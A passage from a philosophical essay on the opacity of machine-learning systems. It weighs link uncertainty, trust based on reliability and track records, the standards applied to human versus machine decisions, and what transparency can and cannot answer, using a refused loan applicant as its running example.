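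Sullivan partly accepts the point. She requires some general knowledge of how a model works, and suggests using saliency maps to rule out networks that rely on things like snow. Ruling them out may be harder than she expects, because Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests showed that such maps can look convincing for a network that has learned nothing. In a later reply to critics, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, she observes that machine-learning models start from data instead of a theory or hypothesis. This seems to strengthen the objection, since Schelling could state what his coins stood for, and other people therefore knew what evidence to look for.

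Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with simple models like Schelling's and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models. Such models describe a regularity but are not meant to represent what produces it, much as someone could predict tides from old records without knowing about the moon.

Link uncertainty also affects the refused applicant, since only research on borrowers could tell her why people who have moved recently repay less often.

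### Relying on a track record

Some philosophers think that people can reasonably rely on a system without understanding it at all. They start from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine is no reason to expect another.

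Durán and Formanek applied the theory to computer simulations in 2018. They argued that researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results without following its steps, if they have evidence that it is reliable. This evidence can come from four sources:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
- checks on whether the results survive changes in the model's assumptions
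- the past successes and failures of similar simulations
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself

Researchers also need grounds for trusting each of these checks. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they can't say where this chain ends.

Durán has since extended the account to algorithms more broadly. With Karin Jongsma, he applied it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021), which argues that reliability can be a reason to trust medical AI without transparency. London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) makes a similar case by comparing AI with drugs such as lithium, which physicians prescribe although nobody can explain why it works.

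Doboszewski and Elder give a more cautious version in their study of how astronomers produce images of black holes. Astronomers combine data from radio telescopes around the world, but the data are so sparse that many different images would fit them. Analysis is also slow (the first image of the black hole M87\*, published in 2019, used observations from 2017), so a fast neural network would be very useful. Doboszewski and Elder would trust one only where other methods independently check its results, and they see little need for it to be explainable there. They are more worried about Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers don't fully understand their simulations of the hot gas around it. A network that learned from those simulations could repeat their errors, and making the network transparent would not correct them.

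The main objection to relying on a track record is that conditions change. Ratti discusses shortcuts, in which a network achieves high accuracy from details that have little to do with its subject. For instance, it might detect cancer from non-medical information accidentally left in the scans. Its record would be excellent, but it would do worse at a hospital whose scans lacked that information.

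The pneumonia model is a more troubling case, because using it could have changed the conditions that made it accurate. Asthma patients in the records died less often, so the model would have passed a test on similar records. If a hospital had then sent new asthma patients home as low-risk, it would have withheld the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive.

Clinical trials of a drug avoid this problem because they test what happens when physicians give it to people. Comparing a model's predictions with old records doesn't test what happens when people act on the predictions. Defenders of track records can reply that hospitals should run trials of models too. That is a good answer, and trials would address the problem with better evidence rather than more transparency.

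Lenders also can't find out whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid a loan, only whether the applicants they approve do. Their track record therefore provides the least evidence about refused applicants, who are the most likely to complain.

Even a well-tested system may leave people without the chance they deserve to refuse or contest its decisions. A physician can tell a patient what lithium is for, how often it helps and what the side effects are, and the patient can refuse it. Our applicant did not choose the lender's formula and can't refuse its decision. If the lender tells her only that the formula's predictions are usually right, she has no way to argue that her case is an exception. In a 2025 review of the arguments about medical AI, Blackman draws a similar distinction, finding the case against black boxes that act autonomously compelling, but not the case against every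 medical tool that nobody can explain.

How much understanding people should demand also depends on what is at stake. Sullivan (2022) argues in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* that the problem of opacity involves values other than knowledge. A listener can ignore a bad song recommendation, so the recommender's accuracy may be all that matters.

### Whether people meet the same standard

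John Zerilli and co-authors argued in 2019 that critics hold machines to a standard that human judges don't meet. Nobody examines a judge's brain before accepting her ruling, and the experiments with stockings and photographs suggest that her stated reasons might not be what moved her. Zerilli's later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, considers only explanations meant to justify a decision, since people need these to challenge or appeal it. If that is the purpose, asking for the grounds of a network's decision matches what people ask of a judge, and asking for the network's inner workings goes further.

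Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022, defending different standards for people and machines. One good reason for a difference is that people know from experience how other people go wrong, so a lawyer can watch for a tired or prejudiced judge. An image classifier can misread a stop sign because of a few pieces of tape, an error nobody would expect from a person. Scale also matters, because a prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants she sees, while a lender may apply the same flawed formula to everybody.

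However, a higher standard can lead to more mistakes. Selbst and Barocas quote Daniel Kahneman's summary of several studies in which people made worse predictions than a formula, even when they had seen the formula's score. They thought they could overrule it because they knew more about the case, but they were wrong more often than not. If a lender replaces a formula with a loan officer so that applicants can get reasons, the officer may make more mistakes than the formula did.

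The comparison between the judge and the machine is also incomplete without the courts that hear appeals. A judge's written reasons are useful largely because a higher court can read them and reverse her decision. They would be much less useful to a defendant who had no right of appeal, however sincere they were.

### Seeing a system without being able to change it

In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), as quoted by Selbst and Barocas, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford wrote that people who call for transparency commonly assume that observation produces insights, which then "create the knowledge required to govern and hold systems accountable". Our applicant's case shows how this assumption can fail. She can see the whole formula and understands it well enough to object to the points for years at an address, but her objection changes nothing unless the lender, a regulator or a court has to respond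 to it.

She may also need to see more than her own case. She can't tell from a refusal letter whether the lender refuses one ethnic group more often than another. She would need figures about other applicants and a law that allowed her to use them.

Selbst and Barocas have a similar worry about explanations that tell people how to get a different result. Such explanations help people meet the rules, but they leave the rules unquestioned and make the applicant responsible for the outcome. The lender can tell our applicant that sixteen years at her address would have been enough without ever having to defend counting those years.

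### Judgment in place of transparency

Wood and Rebera, who mostly discuss soldiers, argue that users can make up for some of a system's opacity with practical judgment and well-trained intuition. In their view, an operator can get to know a system much as a handler gets to know an animal, by learning the signs that it is near its limits.

By default, they would not use an opaque system. They make an exception when people would otherwise run out of judgment, which they treat as a limited resource that fatigue and stress deplete. In one of their examples, a commander is coping with an enemy's preparations but expects to be overwhelmed if another front opens. If she has no simpler system and nobody to help her, she might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles and keep the other decisions for herself.

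This is sensible advice for someone who has to act, but intuition needs feedback to improve. An animal handler sees every day how the animal behaves. The radiologists at Urbanside often never got full feedback on their patients, and a lender gets none on the people it refuses. The people in Kahneman's studies who overruled a formula were presumably using their judgment too. The commander also needs judgment to decide whether she is overwhelmed, and she is short of it. Wood and Rebera recognise this risk and would keep opaque systems away from people who can't assess their own limits.

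Their proposal helps the person using a system more than the person it affects. A loan officer who rejects a score because something about it feels wrong may be right, but she has added a second decision that she may be unable to explain. However, Wood and Rebera insist that a machine can take over someone's tasks but never their responsibility, which would at least give the applicant a person to complain to.

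### What would answer each complaint

Someone who calls a system opaque may be making any of the following complaints. The last column shows what would happen if the owner revealed everything about how the system reaches its decisions.

| Complaint | What would answer it | Effect of more visibility |
|---|---|---|
| It is secret | Disclosure to the applicant or to an independent auditor | Answers it |
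| It is too complex | A simpler model, or a faithful summary | Helps only if people can follow what they see |
| It means nothing to people | Features that people recognise, and research into why the pattern holds | Can supply labels, but **leaves a strange pattern untouched** |
| It is unjustified | An argument that these grounds should count | **Leaves it untouched** |
| It is unaccountable | Someone who must review the decision and can reverse it | **Leaves it untouched** |
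| It is untested | Trials under the conditions in which people will use it | **Leaves it untouched** |

Visibility can still help with complaints it doesn't resolve. An applicant can't dispute the points for years at an address unless she knows they exist, and researchers who can see a model's shortcut may learn what to test next. But once the applicant has seen the formula, the lender needs another way to answer her remaining complaints.

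The lender could answer one of them without showing her anything. If it approved a random sample of the people its formula would refuse, it would learn how many of them repay. The test would cost money, because some of them wouldn't, but the lender would then know whether people with three years at their address are as risky as its formula assumes.
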